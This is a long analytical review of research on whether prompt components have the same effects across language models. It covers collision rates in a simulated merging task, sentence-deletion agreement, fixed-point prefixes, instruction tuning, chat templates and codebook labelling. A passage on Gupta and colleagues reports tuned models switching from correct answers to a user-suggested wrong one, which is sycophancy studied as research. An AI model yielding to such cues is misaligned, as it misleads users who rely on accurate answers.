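If the left car is 0.8 m/s faster and would arrive level with the other, these coefficients give it a 5% chance of going first with human drivers, 50% with o3 and 86% with Gemini. Mohammad and colleagues suggest that a text description may be a poor basis for weighing distance and speed together, though they also mention possible biases in the training data. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

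The two models clearly drive differently with the same prompt. The difference between 0 and 28 collisions would be statistically significant under any reasonable test. But the claim about prompt components requires evidence that a component's effect differs between the models, and a difference in collisions under the same prompt doesn't show that.

### The case for model-specific effects

| Part removed | Indicators met, o3 | Indicators met, Gemini | Collisions, o3 | Collisions, Gemini |
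|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0% | 25.45% |
| History | 4/5 | 3/5 | 2.73% | 38.18% |
| Previous plan | 5/5 | 2/5 | 2.73% | 16.36% |
| "Avoid collisions" | 4/5 | 4/5 | 3.64% | 30.91% |
| "Be human-like" | 4/5 | 4/5 | 1.82% | 14.55% |
| "Keep your distance" | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0.91% | 26.36% |
| "Reassess" | 3/5 | 4/5 | 0.91% | 27.27% |
| Tactical plan | 5/5 | 3/5 | 0.91% | 38.18% |

The most striking contrast came from removing the previous plan, which took o3 from four indicators to all five and Gemini from four to two. Mohammad and colleagues infer that sticking to its earlier plan had kept o3 from responding to relative velocity, whereas Gemini needs its record of the past to stay in control of the car. They conclude from these "asymmetric effects" that prompt design choices do not transfer between models.

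The indicators are a weak basis for that conclusion, because four of them are pass-or-fail results from significance tests. o3 gained its fifth indicator when its relative-velocity coefficient went from −0.57 (standard error 0.50) to −1.43 (standard error 0.57). Only the new value is significantly different from zero. But the change between them is 0.86 (standard error 0.76), which gives z = 1.1, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

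Mooi lists this coefficient for every removal, and the full list makes the proposed explanation less convincing. All seven removals made the coefficient more negative, to between −0.63 and −2.00, which suggests that the full prompt's result was high by chance. Removing "keep your distance", which has nothing to do with earlier plans, gave a coefficient of −1.49, slightly more negative than removing the plan did.

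One of the two indicators that Gemini lost was that the gap grows with projected headway. In Mooi's regressions, the coefficient for this effect fell from 0.68 (SE 0.18) to 0.16 (SE 0.33) when the plan was missing, but the change is not statistically significant (z = 1.4). The result also depends on how the regression is set up. Mohammad and colleagues find that the gap between human drivers grows by 0.17 m per metre of headway (p < 0.001), while Mooi reports 0.05 (p = 0.55) for the human benchmark.

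The other indicator was the straight-line speed pattern, which Mooi judged from graphs. Such judgements can vary, and for Gemini without the tactical plan, he marks the pattern as absent while the paper marks it as present. On his own list of seven criteria, most of them close to the paper's five, Gemini scored three both with and without the previous plan.

One of o3's losses is almost certainly an artefact. According to Mohammad and colleagues, without the instruction to reassess, o3's choice of who goes first "no longer depends on projected headway". Mooi gives the coefficient for this case as 16.90, with a standard error of about 3.6 million and a p-value of 1.00. Such figures appear when a predictor separates the outcomes perfectly or almost perfectly. If the car with more headway always goes first, the best-fitting curve is infinitely steep, and the software reports a huge coefficient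 with an even larger standard error. The p-value then seems to show no evidence of dependence, even though the dependence is as strong as it could be. Mooi explains this and counts the criterion as met. With the same correction, o3 would score 4/5 without the instruction, the same as with it.

Sample size also affects the indicators. Three of them require a significant result, which is harder to get with fewer trials, while the one about the gap and relative velocity requires a nonsignificant result, which is easier to get. Gemini's collisions leave fewer trials for its regressions. With the history removed, 38% of its trials dropped out, compared with 3% of o3's, so Gemini could fail indicators more often even if the removal had affected both models equally.

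### How many trials there were

Whether the collision rates show a real interaction depends on the number of trials. Mohammad and colleagues state that, to reduce costs, they ran each removal five times per condition, 55 trials in all. Some of their percentages don't fit that number. One collision in 55 trials would be 1.82% and two would be 3.64%, so o3's 2.73% can't come from 55 trials, but it matches 3 collisions in 110. Five of o3's seven removals and two of Gemini's ("be human-like" and "keep your distance") fit only 110 trials. The other seven removals fit either number.

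The standard errors in the thesis suggest that o3 had 110 trials throughout and that Gemini had 55 for its five ambiguous removals. For instance, when the previous plan was missing, Gemini's relative-velocity coefficient hardly moved, from 2.12 to 2.38, but its standard error rose from 0.53 to 0.77, which is roughly the increase expected if the number of trials fell from 110 to 55.

### Testing the collision rates

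Neither document tests the interactions. The next table, calculated from the published percentages, shows how much each removal changed the collision rate, in percentage points, and the difference between the two models' changes. The first z-value assumes 110 trials everywhere, which favours the claim. The second assumes 55 for Gemini wherever the percentages allow it.

| Part removed | Change, o3 | Change, Gemini | Difference | z (110 trials) | z (55 for Gemini) |
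|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | +2.7 | +12.7 | 10.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Previous plan | +2.7 | −9.1 | 11.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| "Avoid collisions" | +3.6 | +5.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| "Be human-like" | +1.8 | −10.9 | 12.7 | 2.3 | – |
| "Keep your distance" | +0.9 | +0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| "Reassess" | +0.9 | +1.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Tactical plan | +0.9 | +12.7 | 11.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The instruction to be human-like has the largest interaction, at 12.7 points. Its z-value of 2.3 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, which would be significant if this were the only test. With seven tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers the p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.007, which requires a z-value of about 2.7, and none of the seven interactions reaches that value.

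Two rows show apparent reversals, the strongest kind of failure to transfer, but the evidence for o3's side of them is weak. Without the previous plan, or without the instruction to be human-like, o3 collided more often and Gemini less often. However, o3 had no collisions with the full prompt, so its rate could only stay the same or rise, and it rose by just three collisions in one case and two in the other. If a removal had no effect, three collisions spread at random over two equal groups would all land in the same group a quarter of the time, and two would do so half the time. Gemini's fall from 28 collisions to 16 without "be human-like" is better supported (z = 2.0), though it too misses the corrected threshold.

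### Testing the joint-contribution rate

The strongest evidence of an interaction is in a column of results that Mohammad and colleagues mention only briefly. With the history removed, the share of Gemini's collision-free trials in which both cars changed speed rose by 34 percentage points, from 35 of 82 to 52 of 68. For o3, it rose by less than one point, from 103 of 109 to 102 of 107. The difference between the two increases is 33 points, with z = 4.1, or 3.4 if Gemini had only 55 trials without the history. Either z value would remain significant after correcting for all 28 combinations of seven removals and four quantitative measures.

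The result is much weaker on the log-odds scale. Gemini's odds of a joint contribution rose by a factor of 4.4 and o3's by a factor of 1.2, with z = 1.8 for the difference. The result is weaker because o3 started near the ceiling. Both of its cars already contributed in all but six trials, so the history could have raised its rate by at most 5.5 points. The true change in o3's odds could still be large, since a drop from six exceptions to five is too small to estimate it precisely.

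Excluding collisions causes another problem. Removing the history raised Gemini's collision rate from 25% to 38%, so the joint-contribution rates with and without the history describe different selections of trials. If the extra collisions happened mostly in trials where only one car would have adjusted its speed, the joint-contribution rate among the remaining trials would rise without any additional cooperation. Counting every collision as a trial without joint contribution reduces Gemini's increase from 34 points to about 15 (from 35 to 52 out of 110 trials). Counting every collision as a joint contribution reduces it to 28 points.

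The baseline is also uncertain. Mooi gives Gemini's joint-contribution rate with the full prompt as 56.1%, not 42.7%. With his figure, the difference between the models shrinks from 33 points to about 20, and z is at most 2.4. He may have used only half of the trials, since 56.1% is 23 out of 41, and 55 trials with 14 collisions would leave 41. If so, the rate in the other half was 12 out of 41, or 29%. The rate for the same model and prompt would then have differed by 27 points between two batches of trials, nearly as much as the effect attributed to the history.

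It is still quite plausible that the history affects Gemini more than o3, though the published figures don't establish this. Without the history, Gemini left larger gaps and strayed further from its initial speed, while o3's averages barely changed.

### Effects that look alike in both models

The previous plan, the component behind the contrast between 5/5 and 2/5, had nearly the same effect on both models by two other measures. Removing it widened the average gap by 1.35 m for o3 and 1.30 m for Gemini, and increased the average deviation from the initial speed by 0.16 m/s for each. Gemini started from smaller values, so it changed about twice as much in relative terms, and whether the models differ again depends on the scale. The paper gives no standard errors for these changes, so they can't prove that the effects are equal, but they make it hard to say that the previous plan simply works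 in opposite ways in the two models.

The instruction to keep a distance and take no risks seems to have little effect on either model. Without it, o3's average gap grew by 0.14 m, Gemini's shrank by 0.21 m, and both collision rates rose by less than a percentage point. However, the prompt still contained "Always avoid collisions and drive safely", which could have had the same effect. Testing this would require removing both instructions together, but Mooi did not combine removals, for budgetary and environmental reasons.

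There is also some evidence from GPT-4.1 about the reasoning instructions. When Mooi added them to his minimal prompt, along with a request to be human-like, GPT-4.1's collision rate fell from 70% to 39%. Taking them out of the full prompt raised the rate by 12.7 points for Gemini and 0.9 for o3. All three models had lower collision rates with the instructions than without them, but the sizes of the changes aren't comparable because GPT-4.1 had so little else in its prompt.

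Mooi's work with GPT-4.1 also shows how much a component's effect can depend on the rest of the prompt. Adding only a target speed to the minimal prompt raised the collision rate to 99%. He still kept the target speed in the final prompt because cars without one would stop to stay safe. With that prompt, o3 drove 110 trials without a collision.

### How far the results reach

Mohammad and colleagues say the study's key limitation is the simplicity of its one-dimensional task. They also list the perfect observations, fewer repetitions than in the human data, and the use of a single temperature, 1.0. They note that their findings hold only at that temperature, because changing it can change how often rare events such as collisions occur. Mooi adds that two models are too few to show how far the inconsistency between them extends to others.

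A comparison of two models can show that they differ, but not why, or whether most pairs of models would. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 come from different companies, and their training differs in ways that outsiders can't separate. The experiment also used only one wording of each component, in a fixed order. It removed one component at a time and left the others in place, so the results may not hold for a shorter prompt.

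The human data used for comparison are also limited. They come from 18 people who each merged 110 times with the same partner and, as Siebinga and colleagues point out, could have learned that partner's habits. These people were told to hold their speed, whereas the models received exact distances in metres and advice to take no risks. Mooi notes that drivers in real traffic typically accept gaps of about 10 m at comparable speeds. o3's average of 9.28 m is closer to that than the 3.85 m of the people in the simulator, so removing part of the prompt could make o3 more like those people without making it more like drivers on a road.

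The study gives strong evidence that a prompt that is safe with one model can be unsafe with another, which is reason enough to retest prompts whenever the model changes, as its authors advise. It gives only suggestive evidence that theSizes of the components' effects differ between models, and very little evidence that any effect reverses. An experimenter would need about 350 trials for each combination of model and prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point interaction in collision rates like these, even without correcting for multiple tests.

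## How far models agree on which parts matter

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta (2026) studied when an open model, whose internals anyone can inspect, can help explain a closed one. This requires the two models to depend on the same parts of the prompt. The team ran the same prompt ablation on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families and measured how closely the effects agreed in each of the 55 pairs, whereas the merging experiment compared only one pair.

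### Deleting one sentence at a time

The main test used BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. Each prompt contained three sentences of instructions, a passage and a question. The experimenters deleted each sentence in turn and recorded how the model's answer changed. They made 27,516 deletions across 3,270 prompts, or about eight per prompt.

The score was the log-odds of "true" against "false". If a model gives "true" 90% and "false" 10%, its log-odds are ln 9, or 2.2. If removing one sentence from the prompt changes the probabilities to 60% and 40%, the log-odds fall to 0.4, so that sentence's effect is 1.8. This is a component effect, except that the score measures which answer the model favours, not whether the answer is right.

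Each model has a list of effects, one for each deleted sentence. For every pair of models, Chlenski and colleagues calculated the squared correlation, r², between the two lists. It is 1 if the lists have an exact linear relationship and 0 if they have no linear relationship. It would still be 1 if every sentence had exactly twice the effect in one model as in the other, so it does not detect this, the weakest kind of failure to transfer.

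| What the two models' lists contain | Median r² | Range over pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds with the full prompt | 0.718 | 0.097–0.956 |
| Effects of deleting a sentence | 0.451 | 0.031–0.826 |

Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are close versions of each other, had the highest agreement on deletion effects, at 0.826. Otherwise, belonging to the same family made little difference: median agreement was 0.489 for pairs within a family and 0.439 for pairs from different families. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, agreed poorly with all the others, including the larger Qwen models.

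Random variation explains almost none of the disagreement. When the team ran every model five more times, the results were repeatable enough that any pair could have reached an r² of at least 0.913. But some of the agreement doesn't depend on what the sentences say. Deleting the question, for example, tends to make any model less likely to give its original answer. To measure this, the team shuffled one model's effects among sentences with the same role and position, in prompts with the same correct answer and the same answers from both models. The median r² was still 0.175. For passage sentences alone, it fell from 0.404 to 0.017 after shuffling, so agreement about the passages depends on their content.

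Most of the deleted sentences were content of this kind. About three in eight were instructions, and deleting those had very little effect on the answer. The 0.451 therefore mainly measures whether models rely on the same evidence, and sometimes one piece of evidence is hard to miss. Chlenski and colleagues selected the third of prompts where Qwen 2.5 14B's answer depended most on a single passage sentence. On those prompts, Qwen and GPT-4o had the same most influential passage sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the rest. Choosing a sentence at random would have matched GPT-4o's 29% of the time, and choosing the one that shared the most words with the question would have matched it 63%.

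Another of their experiments, which bears more directly on the question about instructions, used 400 items from ANLI, a benchmark where the model decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The team replaced the whole set of instructions with each of ten alternatives and correlated the resulting item-by-item changes between models. The average r² was only 0.092. A comparable measure for deleting single sentences on the same benchmark had a median of 0.145.

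That is very little agreement, but a low r² here doesn't mean that the instructions had different average effects. Correlation ignores any change that is the same for every item. If new instructions made two models readier to answer "follows" by the same amount throughout, the instructions would have the same effect on both, and r² would give no credit for it. The alternatives also described the same task as the original, so their effects may have been small and hard to separate from noise. (They came from a prompt optimisation run on GPT-4.1, and tuned prompts of this kind generally didn't help other models.)

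### How far a deletion moves the model, and which way

The team could look inside five of the models. Just before a model produces a token, it holds a long list of numbers that summarises the text so far. This list can be treated as a point z in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers. Each possible next token has its own direction in that space, and the further z lies in a token's direction, the more probable the token is. The log-odds of "true" against "false" depend on a single direction v, which is the direction for "true" minus the direction for "false":

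log-odds = z · v

Deleting a sentence moves the point. If Δz is the difference between the states with and without the sentence, then

effect = Δz · v = (length of Δz) × (length of v) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between Δz and v. The length of v is fixed for a given model, so the effect depends on how far the state moves and how well that movement lines up with the answer. A long movement at right angles to v leaves the log-odds unchanged. A movement at 60 degrees to v has half the effect of an equally long one straight along it.

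The open models agreed well on how much a deletion disturbs the internal state (median r² of 0.843 between models for the length of the movement), but poorly on whether the disturbance pushes towards "true" or "false" (median r² of 0.201 for the movement's alignment with v).

Most of the high figure for length comes from the instructions, so it is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Deleting an instruction moves every model's state a long way, whichever question follows, and shuffling the lengths among sentences with the same role and position still gives an r² of 0.681. For passage sentences alone, the figures are 0.599 for length and 0.137 for alignment. The low alignment figure also needs careful interpretation, because the same five models agreed much better on the effects of those sentences, with an r² of 0.394. This is probably because a sentence that barely matters still has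 an angle, and the alignment figure gives that nearly meaningless angle as much weight as any other.

### Controlling for the correct answer

Chlenski and colleagues write in summary that models that agree on an answer "often disagree on why". The gap between the correlations of 0.718 for log-odds and 0.451 for deletion effects seems to support this, but they also show that much of the 0.718 comes from mixing questions whose correct answer is "true" with questions whose correct answer is "false". A competent model has high log-odds on the first kind and low log-odds on the second, so any two competent models will correlate strongly over the whole set, even if their confidence within each kind is unrelated. Mixing the questions does not raise the correlation for deletion effects in this way, because each effect compares a prompt with a shortened version of itself.

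| Prompts included | Median r², answers | Median r², deletion effects |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer is "true", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer is "false", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap nearly closes when the correct answer is held fixed, and it reverses for prompts that both models answer correctly. The reversal is partly a result of the selection, since keeping only correct answers narrows the range of the log-odds, which tends to lower their correlation. The team presents this breakdown as a diagnostic, not as a replacement for the pooled figures. Still, the table removes most of the evidence that the models disagree about reasons in particular. Agreement on deletion effects remains moderate, between about 0.43 and 0.56 in every row.

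### One prefix, opposite effects

A moderate r² doesn't show whether an effect differs between models in size or in direction. In *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) reports effects that clearly reverse direction between models, though the behaviour measured is unrelated to task performance.

The measurement starts with two random tokens. The model adds the most probable next token, the program drops the oldest one, and the model continues from the remaining two. Suppose "red blue" leads to "green", "blue green" leads to "green", and "green green" leads to "green" again. The model will then produce "green" forever, which is called a fixed point. Other starting pairs may lead to a longer cycle. Vera Zúñiga ran 96 starting pairs for each model and counted the share that ended in a fixed point, first with nothing else in the prompt and then with the same short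 prefix before the two tokens at every step. No answer is right or wrong. Because the model always adds its most probable token, chance affects the result only through the choice of starting pairs. For one model, the share without a prefix ranged from 0.615 to 0.792 over four random seeds, and Zúñiga left that model out of the comparisons of direction.

One prefix was a nine-token fragment of a table of contents. It had these effects on six small models:

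| Model | Share without prefix | Share with prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-1B-Base | 0.214 | 0.979 |
| Minerva-3B-base | 0.328 | 1.000 |
| pythia-410m-deduped | 0.427 | 0.016 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 0.510 | 0.000 |
| SmolLM-1.7B | 0.562 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.573 | 0.005 |

The prefix moved two models almost entirely into fixed points and four almost entirely out of them. The direction also depends on the prefix, since a different one raised Qwen1.5-1.8B to 0.979. Rises were less common, occurring in 12 of 72 combinations of text and model in a set of twelve texts.

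Vera Zúñiga proposed five generalisations about the pattern and withdrew each one after testing more models or texts.

| Proposed generalisation | What overturned it |
|---|---|
| Prose and markup have different effects, and the sign depends on the model | Models with mid-range starting values |
| Prefixes always lower the share | More models |
| No text raises two models | More texts |
| Whether a model can go both ways depends on the model alone | More kinds of text |
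| Instruction-tuned models resist being raised | One more text, the opening of a C program |

Prefix length didn't explain the pattern either. One model's share was 0.948 with no prefix, 0.005 with a single start-of-text token, 1.000 with nine tokens of prose and 0.000 with nine tokens of chat markup.

A more mechanical explanation also fit the results poorly. Language models tend to give much of their attention to the first token, whatever it is, so adding a start-of-text token might be expected to affect every model in the same direction. Vera Zúñiga compared the change in attention to the first position with the change in the share of fixed points in five models, and the changes had the same sign in only two of them. The usual account of attention held when the input was real text, so the failure may be specific to the random tokens in this test.

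Vera Zúñiga acknowledges that a general explanation may still exist despite these failures. With so few models, a simple rule can easily fit the first results by luck.

The study's main limitation is that its measurement works only when the model sees very little text. When Vera Zúñiga let the models continue from the last 16 tokens instead of the last two, fixed points disappeared completely in four of the six models and almost completely in another. Prompts for agents often run to thousands of tokens, which is too long for this measurement. The study therefore provides no direct evidence that an instruction would help one model and harm another. It does show that the same text can push models in opposite directions even without instructions or a scoring rule.

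### Looking for the cause

Each company pretrains its model on its own text, tunes it on its own examples of instructions and good replies, and wraps prompts in its own chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. The models also differ in capability. To find out which of these factors makes the same prompt change affect models differently, an experimenter has to change one factor and hold the others fixed. Several teams have done this with small open models.

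**Instruction tuning.** In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five models before and after instruction tuning, using identical prompts. They added a misleading cue, such as "I've grown to believe that C is the answer", to multiple-choice questions and counted how often a model that was right without the cue switched to the suggested answer with it.

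| Model family | Switches before tuning | Switches after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

In four model families, the cue had almost no effect until after tuning. The results are counts of switches, not rates, so an untuned model that answered few questions correctly would have few chances to switch. This is unlikely to explain differences as large as 11 against 5,950, but it could exaggerate them.

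Qwen is an exception, because it was already easy to sway before tuning and became somewhat less so afterwards. Gupta and colleagues point out that Qwen's developers used instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, which might have had a similar effect to tuning, though their experiment can't test this. The results do show that tuning can strengthen a component's effect in one family and weaken it in another, so knowing that a model is instruction-tuned isn't enough to predict how it will react.

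*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) separated the effect of the pretrained model from that of the tuning data. The researchers tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds per combination. They then measured 32 biases known from human psychology by comparing a neutral prompt with one that contained an extra element, so each bias score is a component effect. For instance, before asking what share of a budget to allocate, the second prompt might ask whether the model intended to allocate more than 74%.

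The tuned models resembled each other more when they shared a pretrained model than when they shared tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when each item is closer to its own group than to the other. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pretraining, 0.028 by tuning data and 0.014 at random. Even the highest of these scores indicates only weak grouping.

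Some effects had opposite signs in different models. In the original tuned models, the score for how far a believable conclusion sways the judgement of a valid argument was −0.32 for OLMo and 0.50 for T5. After the experimenters swapped the tuning data, most models built on OLMo still had negative scores and most built on T5 still had positive ones, so the direction seems to depend more on the pretrained model than on the tuning data. The untuned models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5), so the effect appeared only with tuning. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so the difference in direction may not come from the pretraining data. The experimenters trained only a small number of added weights, which may have limited how much the new data could change, but they found the same grouping by pretrained model in fully tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

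These results are compatible with those of Gupta and colleagues because one experiment compares a tuned model with an untuned one, and the other compares two kinds of tuning. Tuning may make a model respond strongly to a cue, while the pretrained model affects which cues it responds to and in which direction.

**Chat templates.** Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, asked eight tuned models questions about themselves with and without their chat templates. On average, the template raised the share of replies with a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI" from 36% to 53%, and lowered the share with claims of feelings from 15% to 1%. Disclaimers rose and claims of feelings fell in all eight models. Maczan gives separate disclaimer rates for three of them, which rose by 12, 19 and 23 percentage points. The untuned versions of the eight models, without a template, gave disclaimers in 12% of replies,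 so tuning added 24 points on average and the template added another 17.

The template also lowered accuracy on maths problems in all six models tested in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026). In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), removing the templates reversed an earlier finding that different models give similar answers to open-ended requests. With the templates, models asked for a metaphor about time mostly called it a river or a weaver. Without the templates, they also called it a mirror, an architect or a currency.

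Templates have strong effects, but in these experiments they mostly shifted models in the same direction, and in the last one they seem to have made models more alike. All three experiments switched a model's own template on or off. Testing whether differences between templates make models disagree would require giving one model's template to another, which is awkward because each model has learned only its own markers.

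**Size and capability.** Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, tested three sizes of Qwen3 on judging whether a passage answers a search query, using ten wordings of the instruction with the same meaning. The score measured the quality of the resulting ranking, from 0 to 1.

| Model size | Average score | Lowest and highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
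| 1.7 billion weights | 0.375 | 0.200–0.475 | 0.091 |
| 4 billion | 0.638 | 0.568–0.691 | 0.033 |
| 8 billion | 0.710 | 0.689–0.727 | 0.013 |

The choice of wording affected the smallest model about seven times as much as the largest. A small and a large model will therefore often show different component effects simply because the large one reacts less to everything. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend across 50 open models for minor format changes, such as capitalization. Tuned models were also less sensitive to format than untuned ones. Since tuning made most models far more sensitive to misleading cues, it may train them to ignore a prompt's format and respond more to its content.

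However, capability alone can't explain sensitivity. After Choi trained the smallest model on the search task, its average score rose to 0.524 and its standard deviation fell to 0.027. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model had a higher average score, 0.638, but also a higher standard deviation, 0.033.

A model can be less sensitive to wording than another and still differ from it in which wordings work best. In a calculation from Choi's published figures, the correlation between scores on the ten wordings is 0.18 for the smallest and middle models, 0.40 for the smallest and largest, and 0.18 for the middle and largest. Ten wordings are too few to estimate a correlation well, and the small differences in the largest model's scores may be mostly noise. Still, a developer could have used one wording for all three models with little loss in score. The same wording was best for the two larger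 models and second best for the smallest, where it scored 0.443 and the best wording scored 0.475.

How far models agree on a part of a prompt may depend as much on what the part says as on which models are compared. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) found that a tag naming a programming language shifted models towards that language in all 45 settings, and that tuned models responded more strongly than untuned ones in all 15 comparisons. By contrast, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) examined formatting choices that leave a prompt's meaning unchanged. These choices altered one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, and a format's performance in one model was only weakly correlated with its performance in another.

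One possible explanation is that models agree about text whose meaning bears directly on the task, because they all learned that meaning from similar sources, while their reactions to meaningless details are accidents of training. The agreement between Qwen and GPT-4o on decisive sentences fits this idea, as does the disagreement over a fragment of a table of contents. But none of these experiments tests it directly. The results for OLMo and T5 also count against it, because the believability of a conclusion is meaningful, yet it swayed the two models in opposite directions.

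## Instructions and histories in different models

If models respond similarly to text that bears on the task and unpredictably to everything else, detailed instructions should help most models, while layout changes should help some and harm others. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) tested both kinds of change on OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.4-nano and on two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion and 9 billion weights. They based their prompts on three codebooks, the manuals that researchers write for people who label texts by hand.

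### Detailed instructions

The first task was to decide whether a message in an economic game contained a promise. The other two were to rate the strategic thinking in messages from a voting game and from coordination games. On the rating scale, a level-0 player doesn't reason about the other players, and a player at each higher level responds to players one level below. A reply counted as correct if it matched a label that two human annotators had agreed on.

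The short prompt described the categories in one line. The long one contained the codebook's full rules, an explanation of the game and, for the strategic tasks, the theory behind the levels. Neither included worked examples.

| Model | Promises, short → long | Voting game | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 73.2% → 74.2% | 47.4% → 81.3% | 49.6% → 81.0% |
| GPT 5.4-nano | 60.9% → 64.3% | 52.5% → 70.2% | 53.1% → 68.9% |
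| Qwen 3.5 397B | 70.5% → 66.2% | 50.1% → 83.0% | 43.6% → 74.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 64.1% → 63.3% | 53.1% → 70.8% | 38.8% → 64.4% |

The detail helped every model on both strategic tasks, by between 16 and 34 points, but the size of the effect clearly differed. On the voting game, the two larger models gained about 33 points and the two smaller ones about 18. All four started near 50%, so neither a ceiling nor the choice of scale can explain the difference. A rough calculation from the published figures, treating all scores as independent, gives a z of about 4 for the difference in gains between GPT 5.4 and nano, in both percentage points and log-odds.

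The long prompt made little difference to the promise task, and its effect may have gone in opposite directions in different models, with a rise of 3.4 points for nano and a fall of 4.3 for the larger Qwen. The same rough calculation gives a z of about 3 for this interaction. But this pair of models differed the most of the six possible pairs, and the 1,494 labels come from only 719 messages, so the evidence is weaker than the z-value suggests.

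Çelebi and Penczynski also found that the choice of model accounted for 98% of the explained variation in accuracy on promises, while the classification rules accounted for 58% on the voting game. They suggest that models have already learned what a promise is from ordinary language, whereas levels of strategic thinking are a technical idea that the prompt has to explain.

These shares depend on what the experimenters chose to vary. The analysis didn't include worked examples, but adding them to the short prompt raised GPT 5.4's score on promises by 16.6 points. If the analysis had included them, the prompt would have explained far more than 2% of the variation.

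Adding the codebook's examples to the long prompt raised accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and task, by between 0.6 and 20.5 points. On the voting game they helped the smaller models most, which nearly closed the gap that the detailed rules had opened. The larger models had led by about 12 points on average with the long prompt, and led by about 3 once it included examples. An experimenter who compared the models only on prompts without examples would have overestimated how differently they respond to a complete codebook. (The paper's headline figure, 82–88% agreement with humans "across the four models", fits only GPT 5.4. The four models together range from 68% to 88%.)

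Once the prompt included the full classification rules, explanations of the game and the theory still helped the larger models slightly. The smaller models did best with those explanations cut to about a quarter of their length or left out.

### Layout, framing and wording

Çelebi and Penczynski tested layout by comparing headings and bullet lists with four plainer formats. With the short prompt, 12 of 48 comparisons across the four models were significant at p < 0.001, and half of those were for the smallest Qwen model. With the long prompt, only two were significant at that level.

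They also tested framing the prompt with a sentence naming the type of game or with a persona, such as a behavioural economist. For each model, they made nine comparisons between framed and unframed prompts at each level of detail. The table shows how many were significant.

| Model | Short prompt: better / worse | Long prompt: better / worse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 3 / 1 | 3 / 0 |
| GPT 5.4-nano | 3 / 2 | 0 / 0 |
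| Qwen 3.5 397B | 1 / 4 | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 4 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

With the short prompt, framing more often helped than harmed the small Qwen (four gains in nine comparisons) and more often harmed than helped the large one (four losses in nine). The comparisons cover three framings on each of three tasks, and the small model's gains may all have come in different comparisons from the large model's losses. The counts therefore don't show that the same framing had opposite effects on the two models in the same task.

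With the long prompt, nearly all the effects of framing disappear. The exception is GPT 5.4. Çelebi and Penczynski describe it as unaffected by such changes, but their results include three significant gains for it, of 2.8 to 3.6 points. The prompts for all three contained the sentence naming the game. That sentence arguably belongs with the content, since it identifies the kind of messages the model is reading.

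Rewording the prompts mattered even less. Translating them into Turkish or German and back changed accuracy by less than one point in every model when the prompt had no examples.

These results suggest that models can differ more in how they react to incidental features when a prompt contains little information. Experiments on one-line prompts may therefore exaggerate how badly a detailed prompt would transfer. However, the codebooks were an unusually favourable case, because they define their categories with formal theory and the messages come from games with fixed rules and a narrow vocabulary.

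The complete codebook also gave fairly stable results across successive OpenAI models. Çelebi and Penczynski compared the labels from GPT 4o, GPT 4.1 and GPT 5.4 using Krippendorff's α, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement between neighbouring generations was 0.89–0.91 on promises and 0.84–0.88 on the voting game.

### Thin instructions and a second agent

An instruction can also have different effects depending on what else is in the system. Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, had agents write constitutive models, mathematical descriptions of how a material responds to being stretched or squeezed. One agent, the Creator, wrote a program containing a small neural network. In some runs, a second agent, the Inspector, checked the program against nine physical constraints and sent it back if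 it seemed to violate any. Numerical tests then determined whether the finished program met the constraints.

The team ran the system with Claude Opus 4.7 and with Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The normal prompts explained the constraints, but for one dataset, on a synthetic rubber, the team also tried thin prompts that only named them. The table gives the share of finished programs that passed all the tests.

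| Set-up | Opus, full → thin | Kimi, full → thin |
|---|---|---|
| Creator alone | 90% → 83% | 47% → 0% |
| Creator and Inspector | 100% → 0% | 57% → 30% |
| Inspector can run the tests | 97% → 90% | 87% → 77% |

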